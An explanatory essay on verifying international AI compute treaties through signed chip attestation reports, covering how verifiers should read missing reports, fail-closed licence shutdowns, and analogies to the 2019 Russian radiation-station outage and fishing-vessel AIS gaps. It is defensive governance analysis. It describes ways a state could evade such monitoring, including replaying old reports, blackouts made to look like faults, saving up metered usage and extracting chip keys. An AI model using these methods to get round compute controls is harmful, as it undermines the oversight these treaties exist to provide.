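# When Monitored AI Chips Stop Reporting: Fault or Treaty Violation?

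## Signed chip reports and the question their absence raises

AI companies train and run their most capable systems on AI chips, specialised processors that large data centres hold by the thousand. Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit what states do with these chips, for instance by capping the computation used to train any one AI system. Such a cap would achieve little unless each party could check that the others were complying, and satellites can find a data centre but cannot show which calculations run inside it. Under some proposals, each chip, or a small security processor beside it, would therefore send signed reports to a verifier, the treaty body or state that receives and checks them.

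Some of those reports will eventually fail to arrive. The cause could be a network fault, or an operator could have cut the connection to hide a forbidden training run. The verifier may be unable to tell which for a time, and an agreement needs a rule for that period. The rule matters even before a report goes missing, because a state that expects no penalty for missing reports could easily cheat by stopping them. No treaty on advanced AI is in force and no treaty of any kind requires chips to report, so all the material on AI comes from draft texts and engineering designs. Practical experience comes from elsewhere, above all from the dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over missile test data.

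### How an attestation report works

Engineers call this process attestation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) defines it as a chip verifying its identity with a cryptographic key unique to that device. Attestation is already an ordinary commercial product. A company that rents a machine in someone else's data centre wants proof that the machine is running the company's own program in a protected mode. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a security feature of AMD processors, points out that without this proof an attacker could alter the code or run a different program and claim otherwise.

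For treaty purposes, an attestation report is a message signed with a key held inside the chip, stating facts such as the chip's identity, its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) or how its operator has used it. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a chip that generates a linked pair of keys itself. The verifier receives the public key before any measurement begins, and the chip keeps the private key and uses it to sign reports. Anyone who has the public key can confirm that a report came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. They also propose meters that count clock cycles or other traces of computation, so that the chip could certify the size of a workload or the number of hours it has been active.

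A signature alone does not show when the chip produced it. If the verifier accepted any correctly signed report, an operator could record an accurate one on Monday, start a forbidden training run on Tuesday, and resend Monday's report every day for the rest of the week. The verifier prevents this by opening each exchange with a challenge, a previously unused number called a nonce, which the chip must include in what it signs. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) lists the measurements, the verifier's number, and a signature over both as the key elements of the resulting message. If the operator resends Monday's report on Tuesday, the verifier rejects it because it contains Monday's number.

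In the protocol described in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026), the verifier treats a wrong number as a sign of a replay. It also treats an answer after the time limit as irregular, because a compromised machine might stall on purpose to exploit the gap between a check and the moment someone relies on it. That inference rests on stated assumptions about one attacker and one machine. A late answer has many more possible explanations when states are monitoring each other across long networks and many thousands of machines.

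None of this determines how often a chip must report. A treaty would have to set a schedule with a deadline for each report, after which the verifier may treat the report as missing. This deadline is separate from the time limit on a single answer, which guards against tampering during the exchange.

### Compliance, breach and silence

When the deadline passes, the verifier may hold a valid report showing use within the agreed limits, a valid report showing a breach, such as a training run above the cap, or no valid report. If the report shows a breach, the parties can argue about the remedy, but the evidence is signed. The problem here is the third case, called loss of attestation, or silence for short. Silence includes messages with a broken signature or an old number, since these also leave the verifier without a valid report, though an attempted replay is far more incriminating than no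 message at all.

Some security designs deliberately stop a chip's reports after tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such design, flexHEG, which seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This auxiliary processor sits between the chip and the outside world and signs claims about what the chip has done. Tampering with the enclosure wipes the private key, so the device can no longer sign any report, true or false. Trouble will therefore show up as missing reports more often as protection against forgery improves.

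According to Petrie and colleagues, a guarantee processor could also verify that a chip was idle or offline. An operator who switches chips off for maintenance could then fill the gap in the record later, provided the key survives.

A gap in reporting matters more when it affects more chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, individual arithmetic steps). Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 50 per cent utilisation, would take two years to reach that limit. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 chips would need about 28 hours if the work divided perfectly among them. A day-long gap could therefore hide most of a prohibited run at a data centre of that size, but only a tiny fraction of one on a 16-chip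 cluster.

### Two decisions and three rules

When monitored chips stop reporting, the parties to the treaty face two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the chips may keep computing while the cause is unknown. The second is whether the monitored state, on whose territory the chips are located, has broken the treaty, or whether the other parties should act as if it had. Either decision can be made without the other, so the parties could shut down the chips without accusing the state of a violation, or accuse it while letting the chips keep running.

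Location checks illustrate the difference between drawing a conclusion about a chip's owner and restricting the chip. A chip can help to show where it is by answering challenges from servers at known places, since a quick answer cannot have come from far away. A slow answer leaves its location uncertain. In that case, O'Gara and colleagues suggest, regulators could "assume the worst" and treat the chip as being somewhere forbidden. This is a conclusion about the chip's location and, by implication, its owner, but the chip keeps running. Petrie and colleagues describe another response, in which the chip enters a restricted mode whenever it cannot confirm that it is in a permitted place. The owner then loses computing power, although nobody has made a finding against them.

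Three default rules answer the two questions differently. Under a fail-closed shutdown, chips stop or are restricted when reports or licences lapse, whatever the cause. Under a presumed violation, silence counts as a breach unless the monitored state proves an innocent cause. A grace period gives the operator (the company or agency that runs the chips) a fixed time to repair the reporting before any consequence follows.

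| Rule | The chips, while the cause is unknown | The monitored state |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed shutdown | Stop, or run under restrictions | No finding needed |
| Presumed violation | May keep running, unless a separate rule stops them | In breach unless it proves an innocent cause |
| Grace period | Keep running until the time runs out | No finding until the time runs out |

Negotiators could combine these responses. A treaty might require the chips to stop at once but allow ten days before anyone draws a conclusion about the state, or it might let the chips keep running but presume a breach from the first missed deadline. A grace period only postpones a consequence, so the drafters still have to choose one.

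### Who has proposed chip monitoring, and how ready the hardware is

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written a fifteen-article draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. States would place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility under continuous verification. A Coalition Technical Body would choose the methods from a list that includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and on-chip mechanisms, so chip reports would be one source of evidence among several. The flexHEG design relies much more on chip reports. Its guarantee processors would replace a trusted third party, reducing a detailed record to a claim such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train" without exposing code or data.

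Two broader surveys cover the same ground. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which kinds of AI agreement states could verify and how. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility. Interest in chip-level controls is wide but far from universal. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), four include on-chip verification, four include kill-switches, and three include firmware licences that a chip can check offline.

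The hardware for this is not ready. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and considers on-chip metering of computation technically plausible but without a working prototype. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

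Other estimates fall in a similar range. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years to develop. Ansari gives 18 months to four years, plus another four years before enough chips carry them. These estimates are not fully independent, because both take their figures from one 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, and Aarne also co-wrote the flexHEG design and contributed to the Oxford report.

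The main difficulty is securing the chip against its own user. Work on chip security has mostly aimed to protect users from attackers, but under a treaty, as O'Gara and colleagues note, the user may be the attacker, with physical access to the machine and a government's budget. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observed that the H100 already contains a private key but thought existing chips were probably not secure against the most capable states. Anyone who extracts such a key can use it to impersonate the chip. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), on-chip methods offer the clearest view of what a chip computes, but they face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges", and a flawed design could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

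Ansari would accept imperfect protection as long as the hardware shows when someone has tampered with it. This is roughly the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency sets for its nuclear safeguards. It seems sensible, but it relies more on interpreting ambiguous signs, and a chip that has stopped reporting is a highly ambiguous sign.

Lawmakers have so far acted only on domestic rules. In March 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, an export-control bill that would require location verification on advanced AI chips leaving the country, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The bill creates no obligations between countries.

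### What the proposals provide for missing reports

Of the four main works, only the draft by Scher and colleagues is written in treaty language, and none of its fifteen articles deals specifically with missing chip reports. The flexHEG design has technical rules for expired licences, but these limit what a chip may do and don't determine whether the state has violated a treaty. Scher and Thiergart excluded enforcement from their earlier study.

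Several articles of the draft come close to covering missing chip reports. Article VII lists, among the permitted methods, remote deactivation that would let the coalition's Executive Council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". Its third paragraph is stricter and requires the hardware to be turned off, and kept off under inspection, when the Technical Body judges that current methods cannot give sufficient assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten read this as a general power-off rule for failed verification, which would cover chips that stop reporting. The commentary on the article suggests a narrower purpose, which is to keep chips off until remote monitoring technology matures. Even on the broad reading, lost chip reports might not trigger the rule at a site where inspectors and cameras still gave the Technical Body enough assurance. On either reading, these provisions apply to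 the hardware and do not determine whether the state has violated the treaty.

Under Article XI, by contrast, a party with a concern notifies the state in question, which must acknowledge within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the concern remains, the Executive Council can help adjudicate and may eventually determine that a violation took place. The article has no rule for the chips in the meantime, and by the calculation above, 10,000 of them could finish a prohibited run well within the five days. Article V closes a smaller loophole by counting broken chips as working until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, so a state could not write off a chip that has stopped reporting as scrap.

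All of this is harder if the chips that stop reporting are in the United States or China. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which makes its proactive decisions by consensus, and either can veto the Technical Body. The monitored state could apparently block the order to disable its chips, the challenge inspection and the finding of a breach. The other party would be left with Article XII, which allows protective actions, up to military strikes on AI hardware, on "credible evidence" of a prohibited effort to build superintelligence. The draft does not specify whether a run of missing reports would amount to credible evidence.

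## Why reports stop and what silence proves

Missing reports are evidence of cheating only if honest states lose reports less often than cheating states do. The nearest measurements of how often honest sites fail come from companies training large models. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. It attributed roughly three quarters of the stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. In 2025, Meta engineers led by Apostolos Kokolis used records from an older cluster to project that a job of that size would fail every 1.8 hours. At the rate Meta measured for Llama 3, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five unexpected stoppages a day.

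How often training runs stop is only a rough guide to how often reports would go missing. A program may crash and leave the chip still able to sign reports, while a broken network card can block reports from a chip that is still computing. Nobody can measure how often treaty reports go missing, because no chips send them yet.

### Innocent causes and deliberate ones

Some causes affect a single chip and others a whole site or several countries, which gives the verifier a first clue.

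| Cause | What usually goes silent | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or server failure | One chip, or the few in one server | Engineers can examine the failed part |
| Power loss | A rack, a hall or the whole site | The grid operator's readings |
| Network loss | Everything behind the broken link | Stored records arrive once the link returns |
| Maintenance | A planned block of chips | Notice given in advance |
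| Expired certificate | Every chip with the same expiry date, perhaps in several countries | The date itself |
| Clock error | Chips that share a time source | Reports arrive with the wrong times |
| Accidental tamper alarm | One sealed enclosure, perhaps for good | Inspection of the enclosure |
| Fault at the verifier | Chips in many countries at once | The verifier's own logs |

A certificate here is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular chip, and it usually expires on a set date. If someone forgets to renew it, the chip keeps signing reports, but the verifier must reject them. Random memory errors matter much less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites two studies of their rate, one giving up to one error per billion hours of a device's operation and the other up to thirty. Even at the higher rate, 10,000 devices together would have one error about every four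 and a half months.

The rate of false tamper alarms is harder to estimate. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe enclosures with sensors for temperature, radiation, lasers and sudden voltage changes. They suggest letting several sensors trigger the alarm independently, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one, but this also means that one faulty sensor can cause a false alarm. They list rare false alarms as a design goal but give no target rate. Even if each chip had only one false alarm a century, a site with 10,000 chips would have about two a week. If the alarm wipes the key or destroys the chip, the chip cannot later report what happened.

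Repairs are a related problem because, for security, nobody should open an enclosure once it is sealed. A larger enclosure is quicker to design but contains more chips that might fail. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rest can keep working after a few fail. A dead chip might then stay silent for years, and the verifier would have to accept this as normal.

An operator could intentionally cause most of these conditions, for example by cutting the power, disconnecting the network, letting a certificate lapse or announcing unnecessary maintenance. A deliberate blackout is silence that the monitored state or its operator causes on purpose. Because it can involve the same switches and cables as an ordinary fault, a missing report alone rarely shows which one occurred.

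### What the pattern shows

Suppose a site with 10,000 chips loses an average of five a day, and that the failures are independent. The chance of losing twenty or more in one day is then less than one in a million. If all 10,000 stop reporting on the same afternoon, they cannot plausibly have failed separately. Either something they share has failed, or somebody has switched it off.

Scattered losses are therefore weak evidence of cheating. They could also hide little computation, since a single H100 would need about 32 years to reach the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But if the verifier tolerates small losses, a careful operator could exploit that by letting chips drop out a few at a time. The verifier would therefore have to track the total number of missing chips as well as each day's losses.

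A whole site going dark is much stronger evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much stronger. Suppose the other parties think there is a 2 per cent chance that a state is cheating. Over some fixed period, a site-wide silence has a 1 per cent chance of happening if the state is honest and a 50 per cent chance if it is cheating. These numbers are invented for illustration. The chance that a silent state is cheating is then:

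(0.02 × 0.50) ÷ (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0100 ÷ 0.0198 ≈ 50.5 per cent

In whole numbers, if 10,000 states were in this position, 200 would be cheating and 9,800 would be honest. Of these, 100 cheats and 98 honest states would go silent. A cheat is fifty times as likely to go silent as an honest state, but honest states outnumber cheats 49 to 1, so a silent state is about equally likely to be either.

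The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If honest sites went dark 5 per cent of the time, suspicion would rise only to 17 per cent. If instead the parties had started with a 10 per cent suspicion, it would reach 85 per cent. The number of sites also matters, because an honest state with 100 sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of going dark in the period, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one going dark. A verifier that treated the single-site figure as the chance of any site going dark would regularly accuse honest states.

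### Second channels and shared power cuts

A second source of information can help a great deal. Suppose cameras also watch the site, with the same 1 per cent fault rate, and a cheating state silences both the chips and the cameras half the time. If the faults are independent, an honest state loses both one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Among the 10,000 imaginary states, 100 cheats and about one honest state now go silent on both channels, so the probability that such a state is cheating rises to 99 per cent.

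That result depends on the faults being independent. If the chips and cameras share a power supply, one power cut would silence both. In the table, each channel's fault rate stays at 1 per cent, and only the share of those faults that come from a shared power supply changes.

| Share of faults from the common supply | Chance that an honest state loses both channels | Suspicion when both are silent |
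|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 99% |
| One tenth | 0.11% | 90% |
| Half | 0.50% | 67% |
| All | 1.00% | 50% |

In the last row, the second channel adds nothing because it fails exactly when the first one does. Even when only a tenth of the faults are shared, an honest state is about eleven times as likely to lose both channels as it would be if they failed independently.

Treaty designers should check whether a single fault could stop several monitoring channels at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three differ in design, so an attacker would have to defeat each separately. However, they would all sit in the same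 data centre, where one electrical fault or flood could stop them together. Inspectors could still interview staff during a power failure.

A power meter can show whether the silent chips could have been computing. Ansari notes that facilities already meter their power. Petrie and Aarne put the heat from an Nvidia B200 chip at up to 1,200 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load would draw about 12 megawatts. If the supply to those chips fell to zero throughout the silence, they did not carry out a training run in that time, whoever caused the cut. If the site kept drawing 12 megawatts, the power-cut explanation is wrong. In the case where half the faults come from the common supply, a 12-megawatt reading would raise suspicion from 67 per cent to above 99 per cent.

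The meter would need its own battery and its own way of sending data, or the power cut would stop its reports too. It would also have to measure the supply to the chips themselves, because a meter on the grid connection would miss an on-site generator. Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way. A high reading while reports are missing would therefore show that the chips were busy, but not whether the work was forbidden.

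An inspector could go further by checking whether a cable is broken, a seal is intact, and the maintenance log matches what the staff remember. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends this kind of focused investigation when findings are ambiguous, along with more frequent sampling at the suspect site. It compares this to the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which may respond to some ambiguous findings by recounting a facility's nuclear material from scratch. But inspectors are slow, and most of what they find will concern the period after they arrive. They would depend on stored records and physical traces to learn what happened during the gap.

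### The Russian monitoring stations in August 2019

The best-known case of suspicious silence comes from the network that monitors nuclear tests. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a weapons test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Within days, several of Russia's seven stations for collecting radioactive particles from the air stopped sending data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. According to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019), the Defence Ministry both operated the stations and conducted the test that went wrong.

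*Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reported that only two of the seven were still sending data by 13 August. Lassina Zerbo, the head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any particles. The arrival times below are from the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, which took them from that simulation.

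| Station | Simulated arrival of the plume | Stopped sending | Reported back by 23 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August, midday | 10 August | No |
| Kirov | 11 August, midday | 10 August | No |
| Zalesovo | 13 August, evening | 13 August | No |
| Bilibino | Outside the mapped area | 13 August | Yes |
| Peleduy | Not given | By 13 August | Yes |

Many specialists concluded that Russia had switched the stations off. William Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, told the Associated Press that a power cut or other failure can knock out one station but is a less likely explanation when several go down. The physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go quiet independently within days of each other (Pollack, 2019, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*).

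That calculation rules out five separate accidents but not one shared fault, such as the power cut in the worked example, and Russian officials had blamed "communication and network issues". But a shared network fault would most likely silence the stations together, and these stopped reporting in at least two groups three days apart. The two nearest the explosion stopped first, shortly before the plume was due. Bilibino fits a deliberate shutdown less well, because it is in the Far East, a long way from the accident. The case for a deliberate shutdown is strong, but it rests more on the order of events than on the number of stations.

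The official explanation also changed. On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was no business of the CTBTO. A CTBTO spokesperson confirmed to ABC News that data sharing was "not binding", partly because the test-ban treaty had not come into force. A state with a broken network would have little need to argue this, though a ministry might do so anyway out of irritation.

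On the same day, Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and "backfilling data", meaning they were sending the measurements from the missing days. He praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators (The Moscow Times, *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says*, 2019). The stations had evidently kept recording while they were not transmitting. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies thought this was likely true of the silent stations in general (DW, *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, 2019). But on 23 August DW still listed only those two as back online, so the first late data came from two distant stations, while Dubna and Kirov, which were best placed to detect the plume, were still silent. A verifier that receives late records should check whether they cover the places and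 hours that matter.

Much was already known from other sources. One seismic station and three infrasound stations in the CTBTO's network detected the explosion, and monitors in the nearby city of Severodvinsk recorded a brief rise in radiation. Russia's weather service later published a list of isotopes found there, confirming that the accident involved nuclear fission. Pollack observed that the list revealed little else. The exact proportions of the isotopes might have helped foreign experts work out the design of the engine, which US specialists believed was meant for a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

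If the shutdown was deliberate, Russia was probably protecting a weapons secret or avoiding embarrassment. The explosion was not a nuclear test, so Russia was not hiding one. The worked example leaves out states like this. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 imaginary states are cheats and another 200 obey the treaty but have some other secret, and that both groups shut off all their channels half the time. The remaining 9,600 lose contact through faults 1 per cent of the time. One silent channel now raises suspicion of cheating to only 34 per cent. If a second independent channel is also silent, a fault becomes very unlikely, but suspicion of cheating rises only to about 50 per cent, and a third or fourth silent channel would not raise it further. Extra silent channels help to separate accidents from decisions, but they cannot reveal the motive for a decision. The same problem would arise with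 a data centre running secret military work within the treaty's limits.

### Gaps in ships' tracking signals

Russia's stations are a single case, but fishing vessels provide tens of thousands. Many ships carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position so that other ships can avoid them. Governments and researchers also use the signals to look for illegal fishing. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three basic reasons for gaps in the signals: too many ships transmitting in one area, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and a crew that has switched the transponder off.

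Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to distinguish deliberate gaps from technical ones in more than 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They first excluded the gaps that were hardest to classify. They ignored waters within 50 nautical miles of the shore, where signals interfere with each other and reception switches between land and satellite receivers. They also ignored areas where satellites normally picked up ten or fewer positions a day from each vessel, and gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies too much over short periods.

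Welch and colleagues applied a simple rule to the remaining gaps. A gap was suspicious if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before it disappeared, because the equipment and the reception had both been working. They chose these thresholds by testing many versions of the rule against a set of gaps that another satellite company had labelled as deliberate or not. The best version wrongly flagged 3.72 per cent of the technical gaps, and 86 per cent of the gaps it flagged were deliberate.

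The rule identified 55,368 suspected cases of deliberate disabling by 5,269 vessels from 101 flag states. More than 40 per cent of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one suspected case. The gaps covered between 3.2 and 6 per cent of the vessels' time at sea, depending on whether gaps longer than two weeks count in full.

The 86 per cent figure depends on the share of gaps that are deliberate, so it may not hold in other settings. Welch and colleagues preferred a rule that made few false accusations, and their published scores imply that it missed about half of the deliberate gaps and that roughly a third of the gaps in the test set were deliberate. If only 2 per cent had been deliberate, as in the worked example, a rule with the same error rates would have been right about only one flag in five. The real share varies. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators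 in the northeast Pacific* attributed most hidden vessel activity to technical problems and only 11 to 16 per cent to deliberate disabling.

Even a gap correctly identified as deliberate may be lawful, because the rules on AIS vary by region, flag and vessel size. Gaps clustered near the edges of other countries' fishing zones and near refrigerated cargo ships, which can take on a catch at sea. Both patterns suggest illegal fishing. The *Oyang 77* switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it fishing illegally inside. But tuna boats also switched off their transponders near reported pirate attacks, and trawlers did so in rich fishing grounds that they may have wanted to hide from competitors.

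A second tracking signal helped to explain these cases. The US trawlers that disabled AIS off Alaska remained visible to their own government through a separate system that they could not legally turn off, so Welch and colleagues thought the trawlers were probably hiding from rivals. Another crew switched off the ship's transponder but left one running on its fishing gear. The gear's signal showed the vessel meeting a cargo ship to hand over its catch while the ship's transponder was off, and both ships turned out to have permission.

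A verifier of AI chips could borrow part of this method. It could record how reliably each site reports in normal times, set aside the gaps it has no way to explain, and look hardest at sites that were working well just before they stopped. But it would lack labelled examples, because nobody has yet observed a deliberate blackout of treaty-monitored chips, so it could not test its thresholds before relying on them. The fishing crews of 2017 to 2019 also did not know the rule that Welch and colleagues would later apply to them, whereas a state that had helped negotiate the treaty could study the verifier's criteria and plan a blackout that resembled a fault.

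## Automatic shutdown when reports stop

A fail-closed shutdown suits a verifier that cannot tell a fault from a deliberate blackout, because nobody has to decide first whether the monitored state is cheating. In the worked example above, a site-wide silence left the chance of cheating at about 50 per cent, which is too low to support an accusation but may be high enough to justify stopping the machines until someone inspects them. The monitored state can also accept the shutdown without admitting anything. Similarly, a broken railway signal shows red, and trains wait without anyone blaming the driver.

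The rule can work inside each chip, through a licence that runs out, or at the facility, through a requirement to cut the power.

### Chips that need fresh permission

Petrie and colleagues point out that sending an "off" signal is an unreliable way to stop a distant chip, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal. Designers therefore make the chip stop by default and work only as long as it keeps receiving permission.

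*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gave an early and detailed design for automatic shutdown, called offline licensing. It was meant to enforce US export rules, and Petrie left open who would decide on licences. The chip doesn't need a constant connection. An owner whose chips have no network link could email a list of the chips' identity numbers and load the licences by hand.

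Each licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for another licence. It checks that the licence names the right chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. If every check passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the cycles to its meter and counts down as it works. If the meter reaches zero and the chip finds no further licence, it goes into lockdown and stops computing until someone gives it a new valid licence or update. Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

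O'Gara and colleagues cite a similar scheme already on the market, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

The 2024 design could run on existing chips through a firmware update, but a firmware lock is vulnerable to physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the lock into the silicon instead. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control logic the chip needs to work, such as a switch that routes data. Each block would generate its own random number and accept only a licence made for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of a chip like the H100.

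### Rules with an expiry date

In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor runs firmware that contains the current rules and expires after a set time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how this might work between states. A small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would hold signing keys, and all of them would have to sign any new version of the rules. Each version would last for a period such as three months, measured by an onboard clock. If no newer version arrived in time, the device would lock down.

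They suggest a lifetime of about one month for the first versions, so that bugs do not stay in use for long. Later versions could have longer lifetimes, or shorter ones again if AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision. If the approvers could not agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, could extend the life of the current one. A device whose rules had expired might revert to a restrictive baseline ruleset that always permits some computing, instead of locking down completely.

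The three designs respond differently to ordinary faults.

| Design | What counts down | After a power cut | While the network is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence (2024) | Clock cycles | The chip loses the rest of its current licence and starts on the next stored one | Runs until it has used its stored licences |
| Security blocks (2025) | Authorised operations | The allowance restarts at zero, so the chip needs a new licence at once | Runs until it has used its allowance |
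| FlexHEG update (2025) | Time on an onboard clock | The chip resumes if its update is still in date | Runs until the expiry date |

With security blocks, a ten-second power cut caused by bad weather could leave every chip at a site locked until the signer replied, even though the scheme seems very secure against attackers. In the main version of the design, the operator could not keep spare licences ready, because each licence works only with a number that the block has already generated.

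A real-time clock also limits elapsed time rather than usage, so an operator cannot extend a licence by leaving the chip idle. With a meter, an idle chip uses up few or no metered operations, so an operator could secretly save up usage and use it later. Petrie and Aarne note this risk for licences based on a cycle counter and suggest that usage reports might reduce it, but that would not help once the reports had stopped.

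### Tying the licence to the report

An expiring licence and a missed report are separate triggers. A chip can detect that its licence has run out, but not whether its last report reached the verifier. Suppose a site must report every day and holds licences that last 30 days. If the reports stop on day five, the chips can keep running for another 25 days. If the reports get through but the next licence does not, the chips stop even though the verifier knows what they have been doing.

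Whoever signs the licences has to link renewal to reporting. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing each licence only if auditors have received evidence that the chips followed the rules. Petrie's 2024 design includes a related check, intended to prevent stockpiling. Owners might save up licences to keep their chips running after the regulator stopped issuing them, so the regulator could demand signed proof that a chip had used its old licences before granting more. A chip that sent no reports could not supply that proof and would stop once it had used its remaining licences.

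An expiring flexHEG update could not, on its own, shut down a single site that stops reporting. A signed update works on every device, so the site could get a copy from elsewhere and keep running. The signers would need operating licences, another option in the flexHEG design, because a licence can specify a particular device.

A treaty would have to specify how many missed reports block a renewal and how many unused licences a site may hold. It should also require the signers to renew when the reports are in order. Otherwise they could refuse for any reason, and the shutdown would have little to do with monitoring.

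If the lock holds, a chip's silence becomes less dangerous once its last licence expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states could show each other that nobody had issued a licence for a given device, and hence that it was not running, even if nobody could inspect it. Proving that a licence does not exist is technically harder than proving that it does. Aarne and Petrie apply this idea to the "missing chips problem", in which a government claims to have lost some chips but may be using them in secret. The other parties could refuse to license the missing chips and worry less about where they were.

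### How long a licence should last

Short licences limit how long a site that has stopped reporting can keep computing, but they also make ordinary faults more likely to shut down the chips. Suppose an operator renews each licence only when it runs out, and the link carrying both reports and licences fails at a random moment. If the outage is no longer than the licence, the chance that the chips stop before the link returns is the outage length divided by the licence length.

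| Licence length | Longest possible use after reports stop | Chance that a one-day outage stops the chips | Chance that a three-day outage stops the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 1% | 3% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 3% | 10% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 14% | 43% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 100% | 100% |

The operator could do much better by renewing early. If the signer renewed a seven-day licence every day, the chips would always have at least six days left and would keep running through any shorter outage. A cheating state would get the same six or seven days of unobserved computing. Careful design probably cannot prevent this, because chips that can run through a week-long accidental outage can also run through a deliberate one. Storing spare licences on site, which Petrie recommends to avoid needless interruptions, has the same effect. Two spare one-week licences give any operator two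 more weeks, whether to repair the link or to compute unobserved. How much time the parties could safely allow depends on how fast the site can compute.

Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore communications or use another route. They could send the chips' random numbers and the matching licences by satellite, or carry them on a storage device. For secure sites, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only. Licences could then come in without letting the operator's secrets out. But reports have to travel outwards, so a site with a diode might keep receiving licences while its reports were failing, unless the signer checked that reports were arriving.

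Frequent renewal also puts a load on the signer. For a calculation about random numbers, Petrie assumed 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day, which comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If a signing service operating at this scale failed, chips in every participating country could stop as soon as their current licences ran out. A fault at the verifier, which normally leaves a gap in the records, could have the same effect if renewals depended on those records.

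### Cutting the power to a facility

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues works mainly at the building level. Under Article VII, paragraph 3, hardware "must be powered off" when the Coalition Technical Body lacks sufficient assurance about its use.

This is fail-closed in effect, because the Technical Body does not have to find that anyone has cheated. But it is not automatic, because somebody has to make the judgement. The article sets no deadline for that judgement and no procedure for restarting the hardware.

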